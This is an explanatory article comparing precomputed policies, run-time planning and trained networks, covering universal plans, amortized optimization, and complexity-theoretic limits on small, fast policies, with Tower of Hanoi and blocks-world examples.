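# Precomputed Reactions, Run-Time Planning and Learned Policies

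## What is the difference between precomputing reactions and planning at run time?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system, such as a chess program, a warehouse robot or a program that books flights, that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of a goal. Its designer can work out responses in advance and store them for the agent to look up. This is fast, but storing the responses can take an impossible amount of memory. Alternatively, the agent can plan, which means searching through possible courses of action after a situation has come up. Planning needs little storage but can take longer than the situation allows. Trained neural networks have become a third option. Training takes a great deal of computation, but afterwards the network turns a description of the situation into an action with one short calculation, even in situations that never occurred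 in training.

### The basic terms

A *state* is a full description of the agent's situation. For a delivery robot in an office building, the state could be a list of on/off features covering everything that matters to the job, such as whether the battery is low, whether the lift works and whether the mail room door is open. Real sensors usually detect only part of the state. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of methods for learning behavior from rewards, calls the exact solution of this harder case "wildly intractable", and theorists often start by assuming that the agent can see the full state.

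A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for each state. It differs from a plan in the everyday sense, a fixed list of steps, because the next action can depend on the result of the last one. Murphy gives an example in which an agent makes two moves, each up or down. Going down first gives a certain reward of 20. Going up first leads to one of two states with equal probability. In one state, moving up again gives 30 and moving down gives nothing, and in the other the rewards are reversed. If the agent must fix both moves beforehand, it can expect only 15 from going up first, so it should go down and take the 20. With a policy, it can go up, observe which state it has reached, and choose the move that gives 30 every time.

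A *world model* describes what each action does. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook chapter *Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods* uses "model" for anything that lets an agent predict how its environment will respond. Some models list every possible outcome with its probability. Others only draw one outcome at random, as a simulator does, and are often much easier to build.

*Run-time planning* uses such a model after the situation has arisen. In a common version, the agent uses the model to simulate possible sequences of actions from the current state to some fixed depth, and scores the results. It carries out the first action of the best sequence, observes the new state and plans again from there. The score for the last state in each sequence often comes from a *value function*, which gives or estimates the best result obtainable from each state, so the search does not have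 to run to the end of the task.

Schoppers (1987) introduced the term *universal plan* in *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*. Classical planners took a starting state and a goal and returned a list of steps. Schoppers's planner took only the goal, so it had to specify reactions for whatever situations might come up on the way there. A universal plan is a policy computed in advance that covers every state from which the agent might pursue a fixed goal. In *Universal Planning*, Ginsberg added the condition that each entry in the policy must be an action the agent can execute immediately. Without this condition, any planner would qualify, because an entry could be "think about it and decide".

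By these definitions, a run-time planner also has a policy. It chooses the same action whenever it is in the same state, provided it always searches to the same depth and breaks ties in a fixed way. A robot that looks up its actions in a table and a robot that plans them could therefore behave identically. They differ in when they compute their actions and what they have to store.

### Four ways to hold the same behavior

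Suppose the delivery robot has five actions: forward, left, right, wait, and hand over the parcel. Its designers know how they want it to behave and can represent that behavior in any of four forms.

| Form | Paid before use | Stored | Cost of each decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table policy | Solving the task for every state | One action per state | One lookup |
| Compact hand-written rule | A person's analysis of the task | A few lines of code | A few comparisons |
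| Trained network | Collecting data and training | A fixed number of weights | One forward pass |
| Planner with a world model | Writing or learning the model | The model and a search program | A search through possible futures |

The storage and computing time for a table policy are the easiest to estimate. With five possible actions, each entry needs 3 bits, since 2 bits can distinguish only four. With 20 on/off features there are 2²⁰ states, about a million, and the table takes up about 390 kilobytes. With 40 features it takes up about 412 gigabytes, which still fits on a disk. With 60 it takes up about 432 petabytes, or 432 million gigabytes. Each additional feature doubles the size. Packing the entries at the theoretical minimum of 2.32 bits for five equally common actions would save less than a quarter of the space, and adding one feature would more than cancel that saving. Filling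 in the table also takes time. At a billion solved states a second, the 40-feature table takes 18 minutes and the 60-feature table more than 36 years.

Reading the table, by contrast, takes little computation. *Towards Efficient Universal Planning* (Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström, 2000) arranges it as a balanced decision tree that tests one feature at a time, so 60 features require 60 yes-or-no tests, even if the table takes up petabytes.

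A hand-written rule can be very short. "If the battery is low, head for the charger; if something blocks the way, wait; otherwise follow the line on the floor" assigns an action to each of the 2⁶⁰ states, because it ignores nearly all of the features. Such a rule works only if the task has a regularity that makes those features irrelevant and a person has noticed it. A rule can also be short because part of the work is done before the rule is applied. Ginsberg points to a universal plan by Nils Nilsson for stacking nine blocks to spell "fruitcake". Nilsson had assumed special sensors that report how much of the word already stands and which block has to move first, so the rule itself had to do little planning.

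The designers choose the size of the trained network. A small network for the 60-feature robot, with 60 inputs, two inner layers of 256 units and 5 outputs, has about 83,000 weights, which are the numbers adjusted during training. At 4 bytes each, the weights take up about 330 kilobytes, less than the table for 20 features. Running the network once from input to output, called a forward pass, takes about 82,000 multiplications, which is very little for a modern processor. Adding a 61st feature would double the size of the table but add only 256 weights to the network.

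None of this guarantees that the actions are right. A 330-kilobyte file can encode only a tiny fraction of the tables possible with 60 features, so the network can match the right one only if the task has regularities and training finds them. Training on a billion different states would cover fewer than one in a billion of the possible states. For the rest, the robot depends on generalization, which means giving correct answers for states that were not in the training data.

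A planner makes the opposite trade-off to the table, storing less but computing more at run time. It needs a search program and a description, which may be short, of what each of the five actions changes. Jonsson and colleagues describe a planner that computes a shortest plan and outputs only its first step, using a program that stays the same size whatever the problem. The plan's length matters because an agent that accepts longer plans and replans after every step may never reach the goal. In their two-feature example, the plan in one state is to switch an irrelevant feature off and then reach the goal, and the plan in the other state is to switch it on and then reach the goal, so the agent flips the feature back and forth forever.

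A run-time planner does its computation when it has to make a decision. With five possible actions at each step, each with one certain outcome, a plain search to depth *d* runs through 5ᵈ sequences. At a billion sequences per second, searching to depth 10 (about 10 million sequences) takes a hundredth of a second, while depth 20 (about 95 trillion) takes 26 hours. If outcomes are uncertain, the search has to branch on them as well, which takes even longer. Good planners reduce the work by discarding hopeless branches early or sampling only a few outcomes per action. As Murphy notes, sampling makes the amount of computation independent of the number of states, but it still grows exponentially with depth.

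In return, a planner can take a new goal and search again with the same world model, while a table computed for one goal is useless for another until someone recomputes it. But the planner's model must be accurate. Sutton and Barto describe a maze in which a shorter path opens up after 3,000 steps. They tested three agents that planned with models learned from experience, and two never switched to the shorter path. Their models didn't include the shortcut, so further planning only steered them away from the place where they could have discovered it.

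The choice between precomputing reactions and planning at run time goes back to a dispute over universal plans. In 1989 Ginsberg objected that a table of reactions must in general grow exponentially with the complexity of the domain, and he used a counting argument to extend the point to circuits of logic gates. He concluded that an agent has to do some reasoning at run time, though he granted that planning ahead for the reasonably likely contingencies is practical. Schoppers (1989), in *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches*, answered that universal plans are caches, stores of ready-made reactions for whole classes of situations. They shorten the average response time but use more space, and he defended using more space without going to the extreme. He also relied on the fact that real domains have structure. Schoppers (1994), in *Estimating Reaction Plan Size*, later put figures on this: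 a world of N blocks has roughly Nᴺ states, yet his universal plans for it grew only in proportion to N³. With ten blocks, there are roughly ten billion states, but the plan size is on the order of a thousand. The two men were partly arguing about different things. Ginsberg (1989), in *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers*, distinguished plans that specify an action for every situation from caches that cover only some, and his objection applies to the former. Jonsson and colleagues thought that neither side had settled the matter rigorously, and doing so took later proofs about policy size.

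### Amortized planning

To amortize a cost is to spread it over many uses. Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, gives the idea a general form. Many problems come in families, where each member asks for the *y* that makes some cost *f* as small as possible in a given context *x*:

y⋆(x) ∈ argmin over y of f(y; x)

In control, *x* is the state, *y* is the action (for instance, the torque to apply at each joint of a robot), and *f* is the negative of the action's value in that state. A planner finds the *y* that minimizes *f* again for every *x*. An amortized method trains a model ŷ_θ(x), with adjustable weights θ, to predict that *y* directly from *x*. *Amortized planning* applies this method to choosing what to do next. The designers do the planning computation once, in training, and the learned function then needs little computation for each of many answers.

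The model can be trained in two ways. If solved examples exist, training can reduce the distance between the model's predictions and the known solutions. If they don't, it can adjust the weights to lower f(ŷ_θ(x); x), the objective value of the predicted actions. Both methods optimize an average over some distribution of contexts, so the model can still give bad answers in rare contexts, and especially in contexts outside the distribution.

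Amos also separates *fully amortized* models, which never evaluate *f* after training, from *semi-amortized* ones, which still evaluate it, typically to improve a first guess over several steps. In his example from image modeling, a trained model took 0.4 milliseconds on a batch of 1,024 problems, while solving them from scratch to the same quality took 8 seconds. The example is not a planning task and the figure excludes training time, but the speedup explains why amortization appeals for systems that must act in real time.

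Writers on AI safety make a closely related distinction between *direct* and *amortized* optimization. A direct optimizer does its computation for each situation as it arises, and picks whichever option scores best under the objective. An amortized optimizer does its computation earlier, using a whole dataset of situations to set the weights of a function. When the agent acts, it only evaluates that function. A network trained on rewards may therefore behave as if it were pursuing reward without calculating anything about reward at the time.

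Direct and amortized optimizers would behave differently even with unlimited computing power. A direct optimizer would find the best action under its objective and model, while an amortized one would fit its training data as well as possible, and that data may not contain a good answer for the case at hand. People disagree about whether this makes amortized systems safer. A table policy doesn't fit neatly into either category, because its entries are computed in advance, as in amortization, but one by one and without any generalization.

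Most real systems mix precomputed reactions with run-time planning. AlphaZero, a program that plays Go, chess and shogi at expert level, uses a network that takes a position and outputs promising moves and an estimate of who will win. As Murphy explains, the suggested moves control how broadly the program searches, and the estimates control how deeply. Training then adjusts the network to match the search results more closely, so the next search starts from better guesses. MuZero adds a learned world model to the same scheme.

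Planning can also happen in the background. In Sutton and Barto's Dyna-Q, the agent chooses actions without search, using stored values and usually taking the action with the highest one. Between actions, it updates those values with simulated steps from a learned model. In their test on a maze with 47 states, the agent needed about 25 episodes to get close to its best performance without simulated steps, about five with 5 simulated steps per real step, and three with 50.

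Nilsson suggested an even simpler change to universal plans, in which some entries in the stored plan would be instructions to call a planner. Ginsberg agreed that this avoids the size problem but doubted that it helped much, because he expected most of the computation to be needed in situations for which the agent had no stored plan.

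## Can a policy that covers every situation be both small and fast?

Ginsberg's counting argument shows that most policies are too large to store, because there are far more possible policies than small files. But agents get tasks that someone can describe in a page or two, and such short descriptions are as scarce as short policies, so counting alone can't show that any of these tasks lacks a short policy. In one sense they all have one, because a planning program together with the task description is a short policy, though a slow one. Determining whether they also have policies that are both small and fast takes some computational complexity theory.

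### Circuits, advice and the polynomial hierarchy

A *Boolean circuit* is a loop-free arrangement of logic gates. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate if at least one is, and a NOT gate reverses its input. When a circuit serves as a policy, its input bits encode the features of the state and its output bits encode the action. The circuit's *size* is its number of gates, and its *depth* is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. A computer stores every gate and evaluates each one once, so a small circuit takes little memory and runs quickly. "Small" here means polynomial size, so the number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the task description.

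The class *P* contains the yes/no problems that a program can solve in polynomial time. *NP* contains those for which a program can check a proof of a "yes" answer in polynomial time. The standard example is *3SAT*. A literal is a variable or its negation, and a 3SAT formula is a list of clauses that each join three literals with "or", such as "x or not-y or z". The problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. Checking one choice is quick, but *n* variables have 2ⁿ possible choices. 3SAT is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem in NP.

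Another class, *P/poly*, captures what precomputation can achieve. *Algorithms and Limits for Compact Plan Representations* (Bäckström and Jonsson, 2014) describes it using a machine that receives an extra string, the *advice*, along with its input. The advice must have polynomial length and may depend only on the length of the input, not on its content. It must exist but need not be computable, so with one well-chosen bit per input length, such a machine can answer some questions that no ordinary program can. P/poly is exactly the class of problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve, since advice can describe a circuit and a circuit can have advice wired into it. Whatever a designer works out before the agent starts, by any method and however long it takes, counts as advice if the result fits into polynomial storage.

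The *polynomial hierarchy* is a series of complexity classes built on NP. A problem in NP is to decide whether some *x* has an easily checked property. One level up, the problem is to decide whether some *x* works for every *y*, such as a move that beats every reply. Each further level adds another "for some" or "for every", alternating between the two. Most researchers believe that the levels are all different. If two neighboring levels were the same, all the levels above would equal them too, and the hierarchy would be said to collapse to that level. Richard Karp and Richard Lipton proved in 1980 that if NP lies inside P/poly, the hierarchy collapses to its second level. Many theorems about policies therefore end with "unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses".

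### Complete and fast, or complete and small

To make the dispute over universal plans precise, Jonsson and colleagues first defined what a universal plan must achieve. Their domains consist of on/off features and actions that have preconditions and switch certain features on or off. A universal plan takes a state and returns an action or one of two signals, "done" or "can't handle this". It is *sound* if every action it returns is executable in the current state and it signals "done" exactly when the state satisfies the goal.

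A plan is *acceptance-complete* if an agent that follows it reaches the goal in a finite number of steps from every state from which the goal is reachable. This is a modest requirement, because the route needn't be short and the agent may do anything, even wander forever, when the goal is unreachable. A stronger property, *strong rejection-completeness*, requires the plan to signal failure immediately in every state from which the goal is unreachable.

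A plan can easily be both complete and fast if it is allowed to be large. For each state from which the goal can be reached, the designer stores the first action on a shortest route, so every action brings the agent one step closer. The decision tree from the previous section finds the stored action quickly, with one test per feature, but the plan is exponentially large.

A policy can also easily be small and cover every situation if it is allowed to be slow. A constant-size planner that computes a shortest plan from the current state and outputs its first action covers every situation. The plan may have exponentially many steps, too many to write down, so the planner uses the method behind a theorem by Walter Savitch. To find out whether state B is reachable from state A in 2ᵏ steps, it tries every state M as a halfway point, checks whether M is reachable from A in 2ᵏ⁻¹ steps and B from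 M in another 2ᵏ⁻¹, and splits each of those checks the same way. With 20 features, it has to store about 20 halfway points of 20 bits each, and it can reuse the same memory for each attempt, so a few hundred bits are enough. But trying a million halfway points, with two checks for each, at each of 20 levels takes up to 2⁴²⁰ checks. The planner is far too slow to use, but it proves that memory isn't the obstacle.

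### Why no plan has all three properties

Jonsson and colleagues then proved that no universal plan can be acceptance-complete, small and fast for all domains unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. In the proof, they build one domain for each number *n* and encode a 3SAT formula in the starting state.

With *n* variables there are at most 8*n*³ possible clauses, because each of the three places can hold any of 2*n* literals. The domain has one feature for each possible clause, meaning "this clause is taken care of", and two for each variable, meaning "set to true" and "set to false". The agent can set each variable to true or false, but only once. It can switch on a clause's feature if it has made one of the clause's literals true. The goal is to have all the clause features on. Each formula is represented by a starting state in which the features for all clauses *not* in the formula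 are already on.

With three variables, for example, the domain has 216 clause features and 6 variable features. Take the formula "(x or y or z) and (not-x or not-y or z)". Its starting state has 214 clause features on and everything else off. The agent can set x to true, switch on the first clause, set y to false and switch on the second. If it instead set x and y to true and z to false, it could never switch on the second clause, because no action undoes a setting. In general, the agent can reach the goal exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

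Suppose now that these domains had universal plans that were small, fast and acceptance-complete. A program could then solve 3SAT as follows:

1. Turn the formula into its starting state.
2. Ask the universal plan for an action, work out the resulting state, and repeat until the plan returns one of its two signals.
3. Answer "satisfiable" if the signal is "done", and "unsatisfiable" otherwise.

Every action switches on at least one feature and none switches any off, so the loop ends within 8n³ + 2n rounds. Each round is fast, so the whole program is too. Soundness guarantees that the formula is satisfiable if the plan signals "done", and completeness guarantees that the plan reaches "done" if the formula is satisfiable. One universal plan serves all formulas with *n* variables, because they share a domain and goal and differ only in the starting state. The plan is therefore polynomial advice,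 which puts 3SAT, and therefore all of NP, into P/poly. By Karp and Lipton's theorem, the polynomial hierarchy collapses.

Because advice need not be computable, the proof covers every way of finding and writing down a plan, including Schoppers's use of variables to shorten his plans. The proof also uses very simple domains, in which actions have at most two preconditions and never make a true condition false. Every shortest plan in these domains has polynomial length, so the difficulty doesn't come from long plans.

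An earlier paper, *Near-Optimal Plans, Tractability, and Reactivity* (Selman, 1994), showed that the polynomial hierarchy would collapse if small, fast universal plans could always take a *shortest* route. This left open whether such plans could exist if longer routes were allowed, since finding some route is often easy even when finding the shortest is hard. The proof above, which goes back to the conference paper *On the Size of Reactive Plans* (Jonsson and Bäckström, 1996), rules out small, fast universal plans even when they may take any route to the goal.

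In a later construction by Bäckström and Jonsson, every starting state has a solution, so the difficulty can't come from telling solvable states from hopeless ones. The agent must first commit, irrevocably, to the claim that the formula in the starting state is satisfiable or to the claim that it isn't, and it reaches the goal only by proving its claim. It proves satisfiability by setting the variables and checking the clauses, and unsatisfiability by counting through all 2ⁿ assignments and pointing to a false clause for each. Choosing a correct first action therefore requires solving 3SAT. A small, fast universal plan for this domain would do that with a single lookup, which would put 3SAT in P/poly. The construction also shows that, unless P = NP, no run-time planner can output the actions of a valid plan one after another with only polynomial time before each.

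Acceptance-completeness puts no limit on the number of steps. Jonsson and colleagues showed that a random walk therefore works as a universal plan in domains where the agent can always undo an action with one further action. The agent chooses at random among the states reachable in one step, counts its steps, and gives up after a fixed number. With V states and E connections between them, the walk takes at most V × E steps on average to reach a goal that is reachable at all. A walk of 100 times that limit will find such a goal with a probability of at least 99%. The program is tiny and each decision is fast, but with 20 features the guarantee requires up to 6 × 10¹⁹ steps, or about 1,800 years at a billion steps a second. The method fails in the 3SAT domain because the agent can't undo its actions there.

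### Chance, rewards and nearly optimal policies

These results concern tasks in which each action has only one possible outcome and the agent either reaches its goal or doesn't. In 2002, two groups independently extended them to *Markov decision processes*, the standard model for tasks with chance outcomes and numerical rewards. An optimal policy for such a process earns the highest expected reward.

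In *On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies*, the longer version of his 2002 paper, Liberatore (2011) constructs an MDP in which the formula is generated at random. The agent repeats an action that adds a random literal until the literals form a 3SAT formula. It then bets on "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable" and draws a random truth value for each of the n variables. Betting on "unsatisfiable" always earns a reward of 2. Betting on "satisfiable" earns 2ⁿ⁺¹ if the random values satisfy the formula and 1 if they don't. With three variables and one satisfying assignment out of eight, betting on "satisfiable" earns (16 + 7)/8 = 2.875 on average, more than the 2 for betting on "unsatisfiable". With no satisfying assignment, it earns only 1. The optimal bet is therefore always correct, so a small, fast optimal policy would again put NP in P/poly. Liberatore proves this for any data structure of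 polynomial size that yields the best action in polynomial time.

His proof has little bearing on policies that are good but not optimal. An agent that always bets on "satisfiable" gets the optimal reward when it is right and 1 instead of 2 when it is wrong. So this one-line policy earns at least half of the optimum on every formula.

Allender, Arora and colleagues close this gap in *A Note on the Representational Incompatibility of Function Approximation and Factored Dynamics* by using *Arthur-Merlin games*. Arthur is a verifier who can flip coins and runs in polynomial time. Merlin is a prover with unlimited computing power who wants to convince Arthur that the answer to a question is "yes". Arthur sends random challenges, Merlin replies, and Arthur then accepts or rejects. If the true answer is "yes", Merlin has replies that make Arthur accept, and if it is "no", Arthur almost certainly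 rejects whatever Merlin replies. Around 1990, researchers proved that such games exist for every problem in *PSPACE*, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. PSPACE contains NP and the whole polynomial hierarchy.

In this construction, the agent plays Merlin and the environment is Arthur. The state is a complete snapshot of Arthur's computation, with one feature per bit, and the agent has two actions, 0 and 1. When it is Merlin's turn, the action is the next bit of the reply. When Arthur tosses a coin or computes, both actions have the same effect, which is to advance the process by one step. The agent receives a reward only if Arthur accepts. The world model is simple because each bit of the next snapshot depends on only a few bits of the current one. The expected reward of an optimal policy is the probability that the best possible Merlin convinces Arthur.

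Suppose a small circuit played Merlin and earned 1% of the optimal reward. To answer a question from PSPACE, one could simulate Arthur against this circuit 1,000 times and say "yes" if Arthur ever accepts. If the answer is "yes", the chance that all 1,000 games fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. If the answer is "no", the chance that Arthur is fooled even once in 1,000 games is still tiny. The simulation fits into a polynomial-size circuit, so PSPACE would lie in P/poly. The same argument works for any policy whose reward is within a polynomial factor of the optimum. Under a somewhat stronger assumption, Allender and colleagues rule out even policies that fall short by an exponential factor.

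They also remark that one can choose the PSPACE problem so that every small policy does badly on a non-negligible fraction of the inputs. The failures are then not confined to a few rare states that an agent might hope to avoid.

| Result | What the policy must achieve | No small, fast policy does so in general, assuming that |
|---|---|---|
| Selman | Reach the goal by a shortest route | The polynomial hierarchy doesn't collapse |
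| Jonsson and colleagues | Reach the goal by any route | The polynomial hierarchy doesn't collapse |
| Liberatore | Earn the optimal expected reward | NP is not inside P/poly |
| Allender and colleagues | Earn a polynomial fraction of the optimum | PSPACE is not inside P/poly |

Before these theorems, researchers knew that *finding* a good policy from the description of a task is hard, but it was still possible that every task had a good small policy. Allender and colleagues compare this with coloring a map, where a valid coloring is always short to write down, even if it takes a long time to find. For some tasks, however, no good small policy exists, so using more computing power for training can't produce one.

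### How safe are the assumptions?

Nobody has proved that NP lies outside P/poly. A proof would also show that P ≠ NP, and *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* (Maier, 2026) reported that this question was still open in late November 2026. Allender and colleagues' assumption is the safest in the table, since PSPACE contains NP and could lie outside P/poly even if NP didn't. But some assumption is unavoidable for now. Liberatore also proved that if P = PSPACE, every process of the kind he studied has an optimal policy of polynomial size, provided that the policy can use past states as well as the present one. Proving his theorem for such policies without an assumption would therefore show that P ≠ PSPACE, which is also an open problem.

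In October 2026, AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a related conjecture that solving 3SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) pointed out that the refutation does not establish that P = NP. The theorems about policies still hold because they rule out only polynomial size and time. In November, AI systems from Anthropic and OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, an analogue of P ≠ NP for circuits that add and multiply numbers. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the October result, then raised it to 96% after the November one in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). His confidence that NP lies outside P/poly can't consistently be higher, since that is the stronger claim.

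The theorems are also weaker than Ginsberg's claim. He expected exponential growth, but they show only that growth is faster than any polynomial. The difference is large in the 3SAT domain. With 60 variables, the domain has about 1.7 million features, so a full table would need 2^1,700,000 entries, while trying every assignment takes only 2⁶⁰ attempts. Both are impractical, but the number of assignments grows much more slowly than exponentially in the number of features.

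### A hard value function with an easy policy

A task with a complicated value function can need only a simple policy, even though agents often choose actions with the help of a value function. *On Representation Complexity of Model-Based and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Huang and Russell, 2023) gives a small example of this and uses it to compare world models with value functions.

The state is a string of bits, four in this example. In each of four steps, the agent picks two positions and flips both bits. It may pick the same position twice, which changes nothing. It receives a reward of 1 for every step that it begins in the state 0000. From 1010 it can flip the first and third bits to reach 0000 and then stay there. From 1000 it can never reach 0000, because every action changes the number of ones by two or not at all, so an odd number stays odd.

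| Ones in the state | Number of states | A best action | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Pick the same position twice | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | Flip both ones | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | Flip the first two ones | 2 |
| 1 or 3 | 8 | Anything | 0 |

The world model is simple. To predict a bit, one needs its current value and whether the agent picked its position once, twice or not at all. The reward is simple too, since it only depends on whether all bits are 0. Circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can compute both with polynomial size and a depth that stays the same however long the string is. (Gates in these circuits may have any number of inputs.)

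For the value function, by contrast, telling whether the value is above zero requires knowing whether the number of ones is even, a question called *parity*. Flipping any bit changes the answer, so in a circuit with one layer of ANDs feeding into an OR, each AND has to take every bit as input and can recognize only one string. Four bits require 8 ANDs, and 60 bits require 2⁵⁹. More layers help, but Merrick Furst, James Saxe and Michael Sipser proved in the early 1980s, without relying on any unproved assumption, that for any fixed depth the size still grows faster than every polynomial.

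Yet the optimal policy is simply to flip the first two ones. No action can remove more than two ones, so no other policy reaches 0000 faster. If there are fewer than two ones, the agent picks the same position twice, which is right for 0000 and harmless for a string with a single one, where no action earns any reward. The policy never has to compute whether the number of ones is even.

Small circuits of fixed depth can compute this policy. Position *i* holds the first 1 if its bit is 1 and all earlier bits are 0. Position *j* holds the second 1 if its bit is 1 and, for some earlier position *i*, bit *i* is 1 and all the other bits before *j* are 0. For *n* bits, the circuit has a few layers, and its number of gates grows roughly as n². An agent that had to learn the values first would solve a harder problem than the task requires.

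*Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (Feng and Zhong, 2023) gives a starker example. The state contains a logic circuit and the gate values computed so far, and each action evaluates one gate. The agent earns a reward if the final gate outputs 1. A good policy evaluates any gate whose inputs are ready, but predicting the reward from the start requires working out the whole circuit's output, which is as hard as any problem in P. The paper also constructs tasks in which the policy is as hard to compute as the value function, using 3SAT with an option to give up at the first step for half the reward. The world model is simple in both kinds of task, so a simple model can come with either an easy policy or a hard one.

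Parity is hard for fixed-depth circuits of AND and OR gates but easy for neural networks, because a unit can add up its inputs and compare the sum with a threshold. With four bits, let one unit fire if there is at least one 1, another if there are at least two, and so on up to four. Adding the outputs of the units for one and three and subtracting those for two and four gives 1 for an odd number of ones and 0 for an even number. For *n* bits this takes *n* units in one layer. Zhu and colleagues generalized the parity example to a broader class of tasks. Feng and Zhong make the same objection there, that small networks with a fixed number of layers can also represent the value functions of those tasks.

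Both papers also trained small networks on simulated robots. Zhu and colleagues found that the networks approximated the value function less accurately than the world model and the rewards in all five environments. In four environments, Feng and Zhong found that errors were largest for the value function, smaller for the policy and smallest for the world model and rewards. These results fit the examples above, but the evidence is indirect because the theorems concern the best network of a given size, while the experiments measured the networks that training produced. The "optimal" values and policies were also estimates from a trained agent.

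### What follows for trained networks

A trained network of polynomial size can be converted into a small circuit. Its weights and intermediate results are numbers with a limited number of bits, and a few thousand logic gates can multiply or add two such numbers. The delivery robot's network, with about 82,000 multiplications per forward pass, corresponds to a circuit with several hundred million gates. This circuit still counts as small because the number of gates grows only polynomially with the size of the network. Allender and colleagues note that circuits of this kind can compute all the standard parametric forms in AI and statistics.

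The weights play exactly the part of the advice string. Training fixes them before the agent meets any particular state, and they stay the same for all states. The theorems allow the advice to come from anywhere, so it makes no difference how much data or computation went into training. Unless the hierarchy collapses, no family of polynomial-size networks can reach the goal from every solvable state in the 3SAT domains. Running the network a polynomial number of times before each action doesn't change this, because the whole computation still takes polynomial time. (A fixed number of layers imposes further limits, which matter for language models.)

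The theorems concern families of domains that grow without bound, so they don't show that any particular domain needs a large policy. A building with 60 features, for example, is a single domain, and its best policy might fit into a kilobyte or need petabytes, depending on how the building works. Many familiar domains do have compact policies.

The other gap concerns the states an agent actually meets. Acceptance-completeness requires success from every solvable state, so a policy that fails in one of a trillion such states is as incomplete as one that always fails. Allender and colleagues' remark about non-negligible failure rates narrows this gap only for domains that encode suitably hard problems, and only if the agent meets the hard inputs about as often as they assume. A robot that enters a new state every second for ten years visits fewer than 2²⁹ of its 2⁶⁰ states. A table for only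 those states would fit on an ordinary disk, but its designers would need to know beforehand which states to include.

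## When does a small policy suffice for a very large set of situations?

The worst-case theorems rule out small, fast policies for some families of tasks. Other families have such policies, always because the right action depends on the state in some regular way. The Tower of Hanoi puzzle is an extreme example of this regularity.

### The Tower of Hanoi

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and *n* disks of different sizes. A move takes the top disk from one peg and puts it on another, but never on a smaller disk. The goal is to get all the disks onto one chosen peg. Each disk can be on any peg, and their sizes determine the order on each peg, so there are 3ⁿ legal states. Moving a full tower to another peg takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves (Romik, 2008, *Shortest paths in the Tower of Hanoi graph and finite automata*). With 40 disks, there are about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ states, and the plan for moving a full tower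 has more than a trillion moves. No state allows more than three moves, so a table policy needs only 2 bits per state, but the table would still take up 3 billion gigabytes.

A few lines of code can replace this table. They compute the best next move from any state:

1. Call the goal peg the target.
2. Go through the disks from largest to smallest. If a disk is on the target, leave the target as it is. If not, write down "move this disk to the target", and then make the third peg (neither the disk's own peg nor the old target) the new target.
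3. After the smallest disk, carry out the move written down last.

The rule works because a disk can move only when all smaller disks are on the third peg. Take four disks and pegs A, B and C, with C as the goal. The largest disk is on A, the second largest on B, the third largest on C and the smallest on A. The largest should go to C, so the target for the others becomes B. The second largest is already on B. The third largest should go to B, so the target for the smallest becomes A, where it already is. The best move is therefore to put the third largest disk on B.

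The same pass through the disks gives the number of moves left, so the value function is as easy to compute as the policy. Each disk that was not on its target gives a 1, and each disk that was gives a 0. Read as a binary number, these digits equal the number of moves left. The example gives 1010, or 10 moves, and after the move the digits are 1001, or 9. Romik uses this link to binary counting, in which every best move subtracts 1.

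If the goal in the Tower of Hanoi is an arbitrary arrangement of disks, the largest disk that has to move may go to its goal peg directly or by way of the third peg. Romik built a machine with a handful of states that chooses between the two routes by comparing the start and the goal one disk at a time. On average it compares only about 1.66 disks, however many there are.

### Compact plans and compact policies

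The trillion-move plan also has a short description. A *macro* is a name for a sequence of actions or other macros. The macro "move the top 40 disks from A to C" expands into "move the top 39 from A to B", "move disk 40 from A to C" and "move the top 39 from B to C". There are six ways to choose a starting peg and a destination, so 240 definitions are enough for 40 disks. Bäckström and Jonsson prove that a program can quickly find any single action in such a plan, given its position. The program computes the length of every macro and then expands only those that contain the position. *The Tower of Hanoi and Finite Automata* (Allouche and Shallit, 2009) surveys related solutions that a player can carry out "with eyes closed".

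Long plans don't usually compress like this. Bäckström and Jonsson describe a task in which an agent must count from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1 using *n* on/off features. At each step it also chooses whether to set one extra feature on or off. Every plan has 2ⁿ − 1 steps with two options each. With *n* = 20, singling out one plan takes 1,048,575 bits, and descriptions of up to 100,000 bits cover fewer than one plan in 2^900,000. As *n* grows, the share of plans with a description of polynomial size goes to zero.

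But an agent needs only one plan, and "always leave the extra feature off" yields one. Bäckström and Jonsson therefore asked whether every solvable task has at least one compact plan. Unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, some solvable tasks have no compact plan that lets a program quickly look up any action by its position. They construct a task whose only plan checks every 3SAT formula of a given size and reports each result at a known position, so looking up one action would show whether a formula is satisfiable. It is not known whether every solvable task has a compact plan that produces its actions quickly in order.

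A task can have a compact policy without a compact plan, and the reverse. *Macros, Reactive Plans and Compact Representations*, by Bäckström, Jonsson and Jonsson, uses a domain that simulates a computer program step by step. At most one action is possible in each state, so a tiny policy can take it. But finding the trillionth action without running the program is infeasible in general, so the plan has no compact form that allows quick look-up. In contrast, the 3SAT domain from the previous section has a short plan from every solvable state, but no small, fast policy covers all those states unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses.

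### The blocks world

In the standard blocks world, all blocks are the same size and the table has room for all of them. An agent moves one block at a time and can only move a *clear* block, one with nothing on top. A block is in place if it and everything beneath it are where the goal requires. Gupta and Nau (1992), in *On the complexity of blocks-world planning*, give a rule that amounts to this:

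1. If a clear block can go straight to its final place, move it there.
2. Otherwise, move a clear block that is not in place onto the table.

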